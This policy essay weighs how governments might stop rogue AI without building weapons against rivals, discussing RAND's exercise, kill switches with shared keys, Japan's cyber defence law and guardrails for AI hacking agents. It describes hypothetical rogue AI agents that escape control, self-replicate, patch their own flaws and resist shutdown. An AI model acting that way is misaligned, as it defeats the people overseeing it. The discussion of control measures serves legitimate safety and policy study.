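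Vulnerable states have also claimed a right to supervise their neighbours. Jervis quotes a summary of how the Austrian statesman Metternich justified overseeing the politics of the Italian states. Metternich argued that every state is sovereign at home, but that a false step there can disturb other states, so the great powers have a duty to prevent it. Britain, which was much harder to invade, rejected this doctrine. The argument is stronger for rogue AI, because an AI that escaped from one country's laboratory could attack another country's hospitals within hours. But a rival would also expect to hear this argument from a state looking for an excuse to interfere.

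### Why hacking makes it worse

Buchanan (2017) argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* that two nations that mean each other no harm will often find it prudent to break into each other's networks.

One reason is that cyber operations need early access. A country can keep a missile at home until a war, but to do serious, targeted damage with a cyber operation, Buchanan explains, a state usually has to enter the target's network well in advance, study it, and sometimes test its code on a replica. This is a problem for the argument's fourth premise, that a state needs to prepare its tools before an emergency. To be ready for an AI escaping from a particular Chinese laboratory, the United States would have to break into that laboratory while its AI was still under control.

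States also hack each other for defence. In the 2000s the NSA broke into five computers that a group of Chinese hackers used for their operations. According to Buchanan, the NSA found the source code of the hackers' new tools and information on their future targets, including biographies of senior White House officials. American defenders could use this to block later attacks. In an interview with Sebenius (2017), Buchanan called the operation great from an American perspective but wondered what the Chinese would have thought if they had discovered it.

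Rival governments would have reason to worry, because an intruder who can watch a network can often damage it too. Buchanan notes that the hackers who wiped computers at Sony and the oil company Aramco needed no more access than a defensive intrusion requires. An implant meant to disable rogue AI would be more alarming if it already contained code for finding and deleting model weights.

Buchanan expects officials who find an intruder in a network to judge the intruder's purpose by how much they trust the other state, how important the network is, and how much they fear intrusions in general. An American implant in a leading Chinese AI laboratory would look threatening on all three counts.

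### What would an implant tell the victim?

Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 50% chance that the United States wants to sabotage their AI projects, and a 50% chance that it only wants to be able to stop an AI that escapes. They then learn something new. Let *a* be the chance that they would see this evidence if the purpose were sabotage, and *b* the chance if the purpose were safety. By Bayes' rule, the probability of sabotage becomes

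0.5a ÷ (0.5a + 0.5b).

If the officials find a hidden implant, and both purposes are equally likely to require one, then *a* equals *b* and the answer is still 50%. The officials learn nothing about American intentions from the implant, but they are probably more worried, because they now know that the United States can reach their laboratory.

Now suppose the United States instead openly offers to set up a shutdown channel that both countries would run. If states with a safety purpose make such offers 80% of the time and states planning sabotage make them 10% of the time, the probability of sabotage falls to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.40), or about 11%.

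These numbers are invented, and the result depends a lot on two of them: how suspicious the officials were to begin with, and how often a saboteur would make the same offer as a trick.

| Suspicion of sabotage at the start | After finding an implant | After a joint offer that saboteurs make 10% of the time | After a joint offer that saboteurs make 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 11% | 43% |
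| 80% | 80% | 33% | 75% |
| 95% | 95% | 70% | 93% |

An offer reassures rivals only if a government planning sabotage would have to give something up to make it. Such a government could offer a hotline and give up almost nothing, because nobody would have to answer it.

Secret tools could also undo the effect of a sincere offer. Suppose that, after the offer, the officials see only an 11% chance that the other state intends sabotage, and then they find a hidden implant. If a saboteur is eight times as likely to have left one as a state that meant its offer, their estimate returns to 50%.

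Some evidence would point clearly to sabotage. Code that slowly corrupts a model during training, for example, is of little use against an escaped AI. If intruders planning sabotage were ten times as likely to plant such code as those preparing to disable a rogue AI, finding it would raise an investigator's estimate of the probability of sabotage from 50% to about 91%. But an intruder may install the code only at the last moment, so investigators might find only a means of access, which could serve either purpose.

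### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

The United States might suddenly need its rival's trust. RAND ran its Robot Insurgency scenario four times with different players, over two months beginning in spring 2025. In each two-hour run, the players acted as the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

Fifty people took part. Seventeen were current or former US officials, seven of whom RAND counts as principals, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 players in the fourth run came from government, but only one of the 12 in the third did.

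In the first turn, players learned of a huge cyberattack on computer-controlled machines, including driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, had spread worldwide, and were taking over factories. The agents had no known motive and did not communicate.

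The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed, and China's place in it changed completely.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war, and mobilise to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop the AI from spreading | Vital partner |

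Players thought the United States could not both mobilise against China around Taiwan and work closely with it on securing networks. But fear of further attacks made them favour more aggressive action, and the same fear would put pressure on a real government to choose before it knew who was responsible.

They did identify some steps that would be right whoever was responsible: strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. None of these requires breaking into a computer abroad.

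Players in every run also wanted to shut down only the riskiest machines. They doubted that the government could do this, since it would first have to know which machines were in use and which were most vulnerable. It would also need help from the companies, some of them foreign, that make and run the machines. Some players suggested building physical switches into the machines, because an intruder might disable a software switch. They also wanted a list of infrastructure to unplug before the AI reached it, but had little to start from beyond the government's standard list of critical sectors.

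Advocates of offensive tools can point out that players in all four runs wanted to attack the rogue AI and asked for a way to do so. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Players also saw value in capturing copies of the AI for study, which could require hacking. But in all four runs they said international cooperation, including with China, would be vital, and they wanted a back channel to Beijing that both sides had used before the crisis.

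A role-play exercise can show what people would ask for, but not whether those requests would work. Nobody played the Chinese government, so the runs didn't test whether China would agree to help. In the second turn, players were told for certain that the attacker was a rogue AI, and real officials might never be that certain. RAND selected many of the players for their interest in AI, made small changes to the scenario between runs, and deliberately designed it to emphasise loss of control. Four short sessions also can't establish how often officials would make a particular choice. The point about incompatible responses is more robust because it follows mostly from the responses themselves.

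### Attribution before action

Players in every run wanted the government to invest in identifying AI attackers faster. They needed to know where the agents had come from, who owned them, and whether the attack was an accident.

Anyone can download some of the best Chinese models, so investigators who found Chinese weights on a server would still know little about who was running them. Even OpenAI needed a week to recognise its own agents in July. In RAND's scenario, a government that spent a week like that mobilising against China would then have had to ask China for help.

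Attribution also affects whether threats can deter sabotage. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller considers threats of retaliation as a way for states to avoid attacks on each other's AI projects. Such threats work poorly against covert attacks if the victim can't establish who was responsible. A state that fears secret sabotage might rely more on hiding and hardening its projects, which would also make it harder for outsiders to notice that one of its AIs had escaped.

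### What Chinese officials have said

Chinese officials already describe American implants as preparation for sabotage. In October 2025, the Ministry of State Security announced that it had solid evidence against the NSA in a case concerning the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time (Feng, 2026, *China rejects US cyber smear*). At a press conference on 27 August 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian called the alleged operation "cyber pre-positioning for large-scale sabotage in the future" and said the United States had never responded (Global Times, 2026, *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head*).

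Lin was answering a question about a much milder American operation. The day before, the Justice Department had announced that, with a court's approval, it had seized web addresses used by two hacking platforms. It said Chinese state hackers used the platforms. Lin said the claim lacked evidence and called it a smear. The court's approval and the public announcement evidently did not persuade Beijing that the operation was defensive.

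These statements are partly propaganda, and China's own hackers have broken into American power and water systems. In July 2026, after reports of a China-linked intrusion into Paraguay's government networks, Lin accused the United States of "systemic global cyber attacks", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. using "cybersecurity" to smear China* (2026). Officials may privately believe something milder, but if they mean even half of this, they start well above 50% in the example above.

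Chinese officials sound much closer to the people who want emergency tools when they discuss loss of control of AI. *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026), a news summary, traces official concern about this risk to a 2024 safety framework, which the authorities expanded in 2025. During a visit to Washington in September 2026, President Xi Jinping said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). His host, President Trump, has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. In October, foreign minister Wang Yi repeated Xi's point and said that China and the United States were responsible for ensuring human control together, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

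This agreement has limits. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for a slowdown in advanced AI, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman responded by warning against "fear-mongering" and confrontation, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Beijing seems willing to discuss the danger of losing control of AI as long as nobody uses it as a reason to hold China back. An American tool for disabling Chinese AI systems would look like a direct way to hold China back.

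### Asking for help from a rival that distrusts you

If something like RAND's second turn happened, the United States would have to ask China to disconnect data centres, compare evidence and search for copies of the AI, probably within days. Chinese officials would first have to decide who was behind the attack. If the AI ran on an American model, they might suspect an American weapon, an American accident, or criminals using stolen weights.

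Rival governments' reaction to an American request for help against a rogue AI would depend partly on what they had already found in their own networks. If China had discovered an American tool for deleting model weights a month before the request, it might suspect that the emergency was a cover for using the tool. A request for a list of Chinese data centres running the rogue AI would then look like a request for targets. Sending an American hunter/killer AI into Chinese networks without permission to disable the rogue one would be even worse, because Chinese defenders would have two foreign AIs breaking into their machines and might have no quick way to tell them apart.

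An argument about who was responsible could delay the cleanup and do more harm than the tool did good. At the doubling time used earlier, a twenty-day delay would leave four times as many copies to remove. The United States might clear some Chinese machines by hacking into them, but the Chinese authorities could order owners to clear far more.

The two governments have started to build the back channel that RAND's players wanted. After the September summit, they announced a bilateral channel for AI incidents, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from both sides. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, said the two countries also held their first AI dialogue during the visit. In *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026), he calls for them to install "guardrails and brakes" together. The two sides also agreed at the summit to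 sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to Wu (2026) in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*.

So far the US-China warning channel is mostly a promise. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that it would carry rapid warnings about serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel could also attract suspicion. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials argue AI safety talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can also read this argument and may share less as a result.

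### Do rivals already assume the worst?

Supporters of offensive tools can reply that this overstates the effect of one more tool. China already accuses the United States of planting implants for sabotage, and its officials have presumably read about the NSA's use of Mythos. A government that already expects American hackers in its most important systems learns little from finding one. *The cybersecurity dilemma in a nutshell*, a summary of Buchanan's book, lists a related objection, that hacking ability is so uneven between states that detecting one intrusion hardly changes a weaker state's fears. Buchanan answers that the dilemma still applies between states whose abilities are closer, and China and the United States are such a pair.

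The table above partly supports the reply. If officials are already 95% sure of sabotage, an ambiguous implant can't make them much surer. But the same row shows that a joint offer would lower that figure only to 70%, so a state that has lost its rival's trust also gains less from trying to reassure it. That makes the remaining trust more valuable in an emergency.

Governments expect rivals to spy on them, but finding out that a rival can delete their best AI model is different. Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about each other's capabilities, whether or not they are right. An American tool that worked poorly could still alarm Chinese leaders if they thought it worked well, and the United States could not correct them because it would have to keep the tool's details secret.

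A rival's reaction would depend largely on where the tool is. Exploits kept in Maryland, or used against a gang's rented servers in a third country, would probably add little to what China already assumes. An implant placed in advance inside a Chinese AI laboratory would add a good deal, because it would confirm the fear Chinese officials have already stated in public. It would also be the only kind of preparation that gave the United States quick access if an AI escaped from that laboratory.

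## Can the capability be built so that it does not become a standing weapon?

A government could try to make its tool for stopping rogue AI useless against a rival's laboratory, or adopt rules that keep officials from using the tool against one. Four tests help compare these proposals.

1. Secrecy: does it need secret access, such as an implant or a software flaw that the manufacturer doesn't know about?
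2. Consent: does it work on a target that has not consented?
3. Inspection: can outsiders check its limits?
4. Veto: can someone other than its owner block its use?

A tool that needs no secret access, works only with consent, and is open to inspection and a veto would make a poor weapon. It would also be useless in most cases where cooperation fails, such as when a server is in a country that ignores requests. Designs that work without consent therefore have the greatest need to avoid relying on secret access and to allow inspection and a veto.

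### Shutdown channels and developers' switches

The mildest design is a procedure for governments to ask cloud providers to shut down a rogue deployment. Officials and a provider would agree in advance on who may send a request, how the provider confirms it is genuine, what evidence the request must include, and what staff do in the first hour. The procedure requires no secret access. The provider can refuse a request, and an auditor can compare the government's requests with the provider's records.

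The channel could also reach the legitimate firms that lease machines to criminal hosts, but not a gang's own hardware.

A government could still misuse the channel. Foreign AI companies rent American processors, and the US government could cut one of them off and claim it was a precaution. But the company would notice at once, so the channel would not work for secret sabotage, and a laboratory with its own data centre would not be exposed.

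Developers can also build shutdown features into their services, such as an automatic stop when an agent leaves its test network. These features are in the software around the model, so anyone else who obtains the weights can run a copy without them. Barnett and colleagues list models that run only on particular hardware as a possible remedy, but give the idea their lowest grade for technical readiness.

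A more speculative idea is to train a model to stop whenever it reads a secret phrase. Officials could then stop rogue copies without breaking into any computers, by putting the phrase on websites the copies visit. But the phrase would also stop legitimate copies, so anyone who learned it could disrupt the hospitals and companies that use the model. A criminal with the weights could also try to train the model to ignore the phrase.

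### Off-switches that need several keys

An off-switch in the hardware would work no matter which model was running. Barnett and colleagues give their top readiness grade to data-centre controls, such as kill switches for the chips, and their lowest to controls inside the chips themselves.

To prevent one government from using the switch alone, designers could require several parties to approve each shutdown. The switch would obey only an instruction with a valid digital signature, and the designers would split the signing key among, say, five holders, any three of whom could sign together. The basic method uses school algebra. Three points fix a parabola, but many different parabolas pass through any two points. The designers hide the key as the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and give each holder one point on the curve. Three holders can then work out the key, but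 two can't. (Real systems use whole numbers that wrap round, like hours on a clock, so that two holders learn nothing at all.)

Suppose each holder has a 90% chance of answering within an hour, and a 10% chance over a year of losing control of its share to thieves or political pressure. These figures are invented, and the calculations assume the holders are independent.

| Holders who must sign | Chance of a shutdown within the hour | Chance that misuse becomes possible within a year |
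|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 5 | Over 99.9% | 41% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| All 5 | 59% | 0.001% |

Requiring three of five holders to approve a shutdown seems a good compromise only if the holders are independent, and they are not if most of them answer to allied governments. A switch that the United States and two of its allies could operate would do little to reassure China. If every shutdown also needed China's signature, China might trust the switch, but nobody could use it to stop an AI that China was protecting.

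Sharing the keys gives each holder a veto over shutdowns only if the keys are used to stop the chips. In some designs, chips instead switch themselves off unless they regularly receive a fresh licence. If all five holders must sign each licence, any one of them can turn off every chip by refusing, and so could use the shared keys as a weapon.

### The H20 dispute

In 2025 China accused Nvidia of something close to a single-key switch in the H20, an AI chip the company had weakened to comply with US export controls. The US government blocked the chip's sale to China in April and agreed in July to let sales resume. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip, but published no technical evidence of them. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to report their location, and claimed that American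 experts considered Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology mature.

Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors for remote control. Its chief security officer, David Reber, then argued in a company blog post that they should never have any. He considered a built-in kill switch a permanent flaw that hackers would look for and the chip's owner could not control. He cited as a precedent the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers found weaknesses.

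Both sides had other motives, since Nvidia wanted to sell chips in China and Beijing wanted its companies to buy Chinese ones, but the worry is still reasonable. If only the manufacturer or its government controls a remote switch, it can use the switch without the owner's consent, and nobody else can block it. Buyers would struggle to find the switch in a chip with tens of billions of transistors. It could also be a more powerful weapon than most exploits, because one command might stop every laboratory that had bought the chip.

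Even the suspicion of a switch can drive buyers away. Chinese officials soon discouraged companies from buying the H20, and if a country gets its chips elsewhere, even a switch meant only for emergencies can't disable them. Sharing the keys would solve this only if buyers could also be sure that the chip had no second switch with a single key.

### Tools that work on one model, or expire

An agency could design the hacking tool to delete only one model's weights. The tool would have to compare samples of the weights in each large file with the rogue model's and accept a close match. It couldn't rely on an ordinary cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file, because changing a single number in the file changes the fingerprint completely. An AI could then avoid deletion by making a trivial edit to its weights.

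This check protects bystanders from mistakes, but it does little to protect a rival from a deliberate attack, because the agency could remove it in minutes. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and that most researchers attribute to the United States and Israel, had limits of both kinds but was still an attack on another state's most sensitive programme. It infected about 100,000 computers but did physical damage only where it found the industrial equipment its developers had specified, and they set it to stop spreading on 24 June 2012.

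Encryption can make a restriction harder to remove. Gauss, spying software that the security firm Kaspersky described in 2012, contained a section that would unlock only on computers with a particular combination of folders. An agency could similarly lock its deletion code with a key calculated from the rogue model's weights. Someone who stole the tool could not then use it on anything else. But the agency would still have the original code, and the locked version would be harder for outsiders to inspect.

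A tool could also require a new signature each month from a judge or oversight body. This might restrain staff who wanted to break the rules, but a government that decided to break them could make a copy of the tool without the check.

| Design | Needs secret access? | Works without consent? | Can outsiders check its limits? | Can someone else block it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud shutdown channel | No | Against the customer, but not the host | Yes | Yes, the provider |
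| Developer's shutdown feature | No | No, once someone else has the weights | Partly | Yes, whoever runs the copy |
| Data-centre switch with shared keys | No | Only where someone has installed it | Mostly, by inspecting the site | Yes, the other keyholders |
| Chip switch with one key | Possibly | Yes | Hardly | No |
| Hacking tool for one model | Usually | Yes | Only if the agency shares the code | No |
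| Hacking tool with monthly signatures | Usually | Yes | Partly | Yes, unless the agency removes the check |

### What rules can add

Legal limits apply to the people who use the tool, and people are harder to copy than code. Requiring a warrant for each operation lets a judge block it and limits the agency to a named target. This works better against an AI on a few known servers than against one that moves every hour, though a judge could approve action against any copy of one model for a fixed number of days. The judge also sees only the evidence that the agency presents, and a foreign laboratory has no one at the hearing to argue its side.

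An expiry date is more likely to make legislators debate a power than to end it. Since 2008, the US Congress has repeatedly renewed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. Reports to a legislature also help mainly after the power has been used.

Separating the emergency team from military units would make it harder to lend people and tools to a campaign against a rival. The separation would also be expensive, because skilled hackers are scarce.

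Governments could shrink their stock of exploits by promptly telling manufacturers about software flaws. The danger of keeping exploits became clear in 2017, when unknown hackers published EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows that the NSA had reportedly kept for more than five years. Within weeks, attackers used it in WannaCry, which locked computers around the world, including in British hospitals. Microsoft had issued a patch in March, but many owners had not installed it.

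Suppose an agency finds two useful flaws a month, and others fix 10% of its stock each month. If it never reports any, its stock settles at 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20 flaws. If it must report each one after three months, the stock settles at 2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81), or about five. The smaller stock would be less harmful if stolen, but less likely to contain the right exploit in an emergency. AI may weaken both effects. An agency whose AI agents can find a new way in within a day has less need of a stock, so a reporting rule would neither hinder its emergency response much nor restrain it much.

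Governments could avoid some intrusions by agreeing in advance to cooperate. Two governments could settle what evidence justifies a shutdown, who carries it out, and whether a joint team may enter a server when its host does not answer. This would help when a government hesitates because it doubts the evidence, but not when it wants to keep the AI running.

### Japan's active cyber defence law

A law that Japan's parliament passed in May 2025 gives officials a power close to the one advocates want, and most of the limits on that power are public. The government's summary of the law, *サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について* (内閣官房国家サイバー統括室, 2025), explains how officials may enter and disable a server involved in a cyberattack.

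In Japan, specially designated police officers may intervene when they find traffic from an actual or suspected cyberattack and urgent action is needed to prevent serious harm to people or property. They can order the administrator of the server involved to fix the problem, or stop or delete the attacking software themselves. If the server may be abroad, only officers of the National Police Agency can do this. The prime minister can also order the military to join the police in countering a sophisticated attack on important computers by a group backed by a foreign government, if the job requires skills or information that the military has. Military personnel who guard their own or American forces' computers in Japan have a similar power.

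Before acting abroad, officers must consult the foreign minister, who checks that the operation complies with international law. They also need approval from a new oversight commission. The prime minister appoints its five members with the consent of both houses of parliament. When there is no time to get approval, officers can act first and notify the commission promptly afterwards, and it can then make recommendations.

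Operating guidelines issued in December 2025 by Japan's National Security Council, *アクセス・無害化措置の運用に関する指針* (国家安全保障会議, 2025), also require the council's ministers to deliberate on a policy before officers disable any foreign server. The guidelines are mainly meant for campaigns of repeated attacks, so one policy could presumably cover many servers. The police and military report back to the council, and officers must notify the server's administrator.

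The commission must also report to parliament the numbers of requests, approvals and after-the-fact notices, separately for the police and the military, so that members can see how often officials acted without prior approval.

Japan's commission was created on 1 April 2026 and the disabling power took effect on 1 October, according to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026). New powers to collect communications data, which should help find attackers' servers, do not start until November 2027. On 26 October Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said the government would choose from all its options, including disabling servers, and carry out the ones it chose, according to *サイバーセキュリティに関する関係閣僚会議* (首相官邸, 2026), a statement from her office. No operation had become public by early December.

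Police could probably use the power against a rogue AI that was attacking Japanese hospitals from a foreign server, since their authority depends on the attack, not who is behind it. The military would have trouble joining in, because an AI that nobody controls has no foreign government behind it. The power would not cover an AI that had copied itself to a server but was attacking nobody, or a rival laboratory that was merely ahead or careless. Excluding such laboratories makes attack traffic a much safer trigger than a judgement about whether an AI is under control.

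International law also limits these operations. If one would violate another country's sovereignty, Japan plans to rely on the doctrine of necessity, which can excuse a breach when it is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. The operation also must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. Deleting a gang's malware could meet this standard, but deleting a rival's leading AI model probably could not.

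The weak points are familiar. If an AI copied itself every hour, the exception for urgent cases would become the normal procedure. The police and military teams work in the same building, which makes it easier for them to coordinate but harder to keep them separate. Officers would typically enter through a flaw already in the server. According to the government's summary, a hijacked server should have one unless the hijacker has repaired it. A capable AI might well repair the flaw, and the police would then need a better exploit. The government may tell manufacturers about flaws it finds, but the law does not require it to.

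Critics doubted the limits in Japan's cybersecurity law from the start. In *能動的サイバー防御法案は、インターネット常時監視法案・サイバー版先制攻撃法案だ!* (海渡, 2025), a talk given while the bill was before parliament, the lawyer Yuichi Kaido called it a law for cyber first strikes. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan's New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture* describes the commission's independence and effectiveness as unclear. Opposition parties feared that police would use the law to gather evidence for criminal cases. Communications of the ACM's *Securing Japan from Online Attacks* reports that even the parties supporting the bill added a resolution demanding that it be used only for cyber defence.

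Some of the law's supporters describe it much as Kaido does. When the power took effect, a senior government figure likened it to the ability to strike enemy bases, according to *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置* (テレ朝NEWS, 2026). A rival government caught in a security dilemma would probably give that remark more weight than the commission.

Pressure to expand the law came within weeks of the disabling power taking effect. *Japan Announces Emergency Cybersecurity Package Following a Wave of Attacks* (SecurityWeek, 2026) reports that intruders had broken into dozens of companies and government agencies. On 6 November Takaichi ordered a study of amendments to strengthen information gathering (首相官邸, 2026, the second statement with the same title). Yuichiro Tamaki, who leads the Democratic Party for the People, had already said that attackers' use of AI might have made the system obsolete,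 and proposed a version "2.0" (*国民民主・玉木代表、能動的サイバー防御の法改正を提起 攻撃型AIに備える「2.0」*, 日本時事新聞, 2026). Takaichi's study concerns finding attackers, not choosing new targets. But when she ordered it, the disabling power was five weeks old and nobody had publicly reported using it.

### Guardrails for AI agents that hack

If the tool is an AI agent, it also needs limits that keep it from going rogue. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, published in August 2026, proposes eight guardrails for companies that might use such agents under that month's White House memorandum. Engineers would test each agent on realistic closed networks, monitor it in real time, keep tamper-proof logs, and build in a way to constrain it or shut it down. Senior officials would certify that the agent was fit for use, and political leaders would certify that using it was appropriate. Congressional committees would be told the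 decision and the reasons for it, whether or not they approved the agent. The other proposals would narrow the set of targets, strengthen penalties for companies that break their contracts or act negligently, and tighten reporting, including to Congress, when an agent exceeds its limits.

Specialists in autonomous hacking agents have also suggested designing agents to destroy themselves if they begin to behave abnormally. They propose that senior leaders approve high-risk operations based on written risk assessments, and that states affirm that norms against attacking civilians, critical infrastructure and nuclear command systems apply to AI agents too.

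Most of these measures would keep an agent under its operators' control but not stop the operators from sending it into a rival's laboratory. An agent that engineers have tested thoroughly and can recall at any moment is also a better weapon. The narrower targets, the notices to Congress and the international norms do more to prevent deliberate misuse. Logs help too, if an outside body keeps a copy that the agency can't alter, but they cover only the operations the agency runs through the logged system.

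### What can a rival check?

A government can limit one tool, but it can't prove that it has no others. Inspectors can count missiles because missiles are large and need factories and launchers. An exploit is a small file, so an agency can delete it in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere. The agency also can't safely show inspectors the exploits it has, because the inspectors could then use them or have the manufacturer fix the flaws.

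Defenders of safeguards can reply that a rival can check on them without seeing every file. It can read the law, follow budgets and job advertisements, note whether the emergency team answers to the police or the military, and compare official reports with the operations that victims discover. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a government can have secret budgets and reassign staff quickly. But moving a few hundred people to a new mission is harder to hide than copying a file, and it could give a rival some warning.

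Targets are probably the easiest of these to check, because the rival can search its own networks. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 50% chance that the United States has broken a promise not to plant implants in their AI laboratories, and that a yearly search has a 30% chance of finding an implant if one exists. After three searches that find nothing, their estimate falls to 0.7³ ÷ (1 + 0.7³), or about 26%. If they instead inspected American agencies for hidden exploits, with a 1% chance of finding any that existed, finding nothing would lower their estimate only from 50% to 49.7%. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that states should promise to stay out of certain networks rather than promise not to own certain tools. The argument is weaker for very stealthy implants, because a search that finds nothing is then less informative.

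### Ranking the options

The table ranks the options from least to most reusable capability left behind. Where two options leave similar amounts, the one that handles more of the cases that cooperation does not cover comes first. The ratings are judgements.

| Rank | Option | Cases beyond cooperation that it covers | Reusable capability left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warrants to clean hacked machines through known flaws or the attacker's own commands | Many machines whose owners do not know about the intrusion | Little |
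| 2 | Shutdown channels with cloud providers and their suppliers | Criminal hosts that lease machines from legitimate firms | Little, and only against customers |
| 3 | Prior agreements with other states | Governments that hesitate because they doubt the evidence | Little |
| 4 | Data-centre switches with shared keys | Few, since a government sheltering an AI would not install or honour them | Little, if the keyholders are independent |
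| 5 | Developers' shutdown features | Almost none | Little |
| 6 | Police-led hacking team, with outside approval for each operation and prompt disclosure of flaws | Many servers in uncooperative countries, and some hardware that gangs own | Moderate, mainly staff and control software |
| 7 | Military or intelligence team with a secret stock of exploits | Somewhat more, including better-defended servers | High |
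| 8 | Chip switch with one key | Potentially any machine with the chip, until rivals stop buying it | Very high |
| 9 | Implants placed in rival laboratories in advance | An AI that escapes from one of those laboratories | Very high |

A government could adopt the first five options together without giving rivals much new to fear. But those options would not reach servers in countries that refuse to help, or most hardware that gangs own. A police-led team is the least dangerous option that reaches many of those machines, but it is also the first that starts to build a reusable capability.

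The order of the sixth and seventh options depends on which rogue AI a government expects. The military team adds danger and little benefit against a gang with a dozen rented servers. But better exploits and a faster start might matter a great deal against an AI that repairs its own security flaws and copies itself quickly, and someone who thinks such an AI is likely could reasonably put the military team first. Placing implants in advance is harder to defend, because it would help only if an AI escaped from one of the chosen laboratories and would alarm rivals more than any other option.
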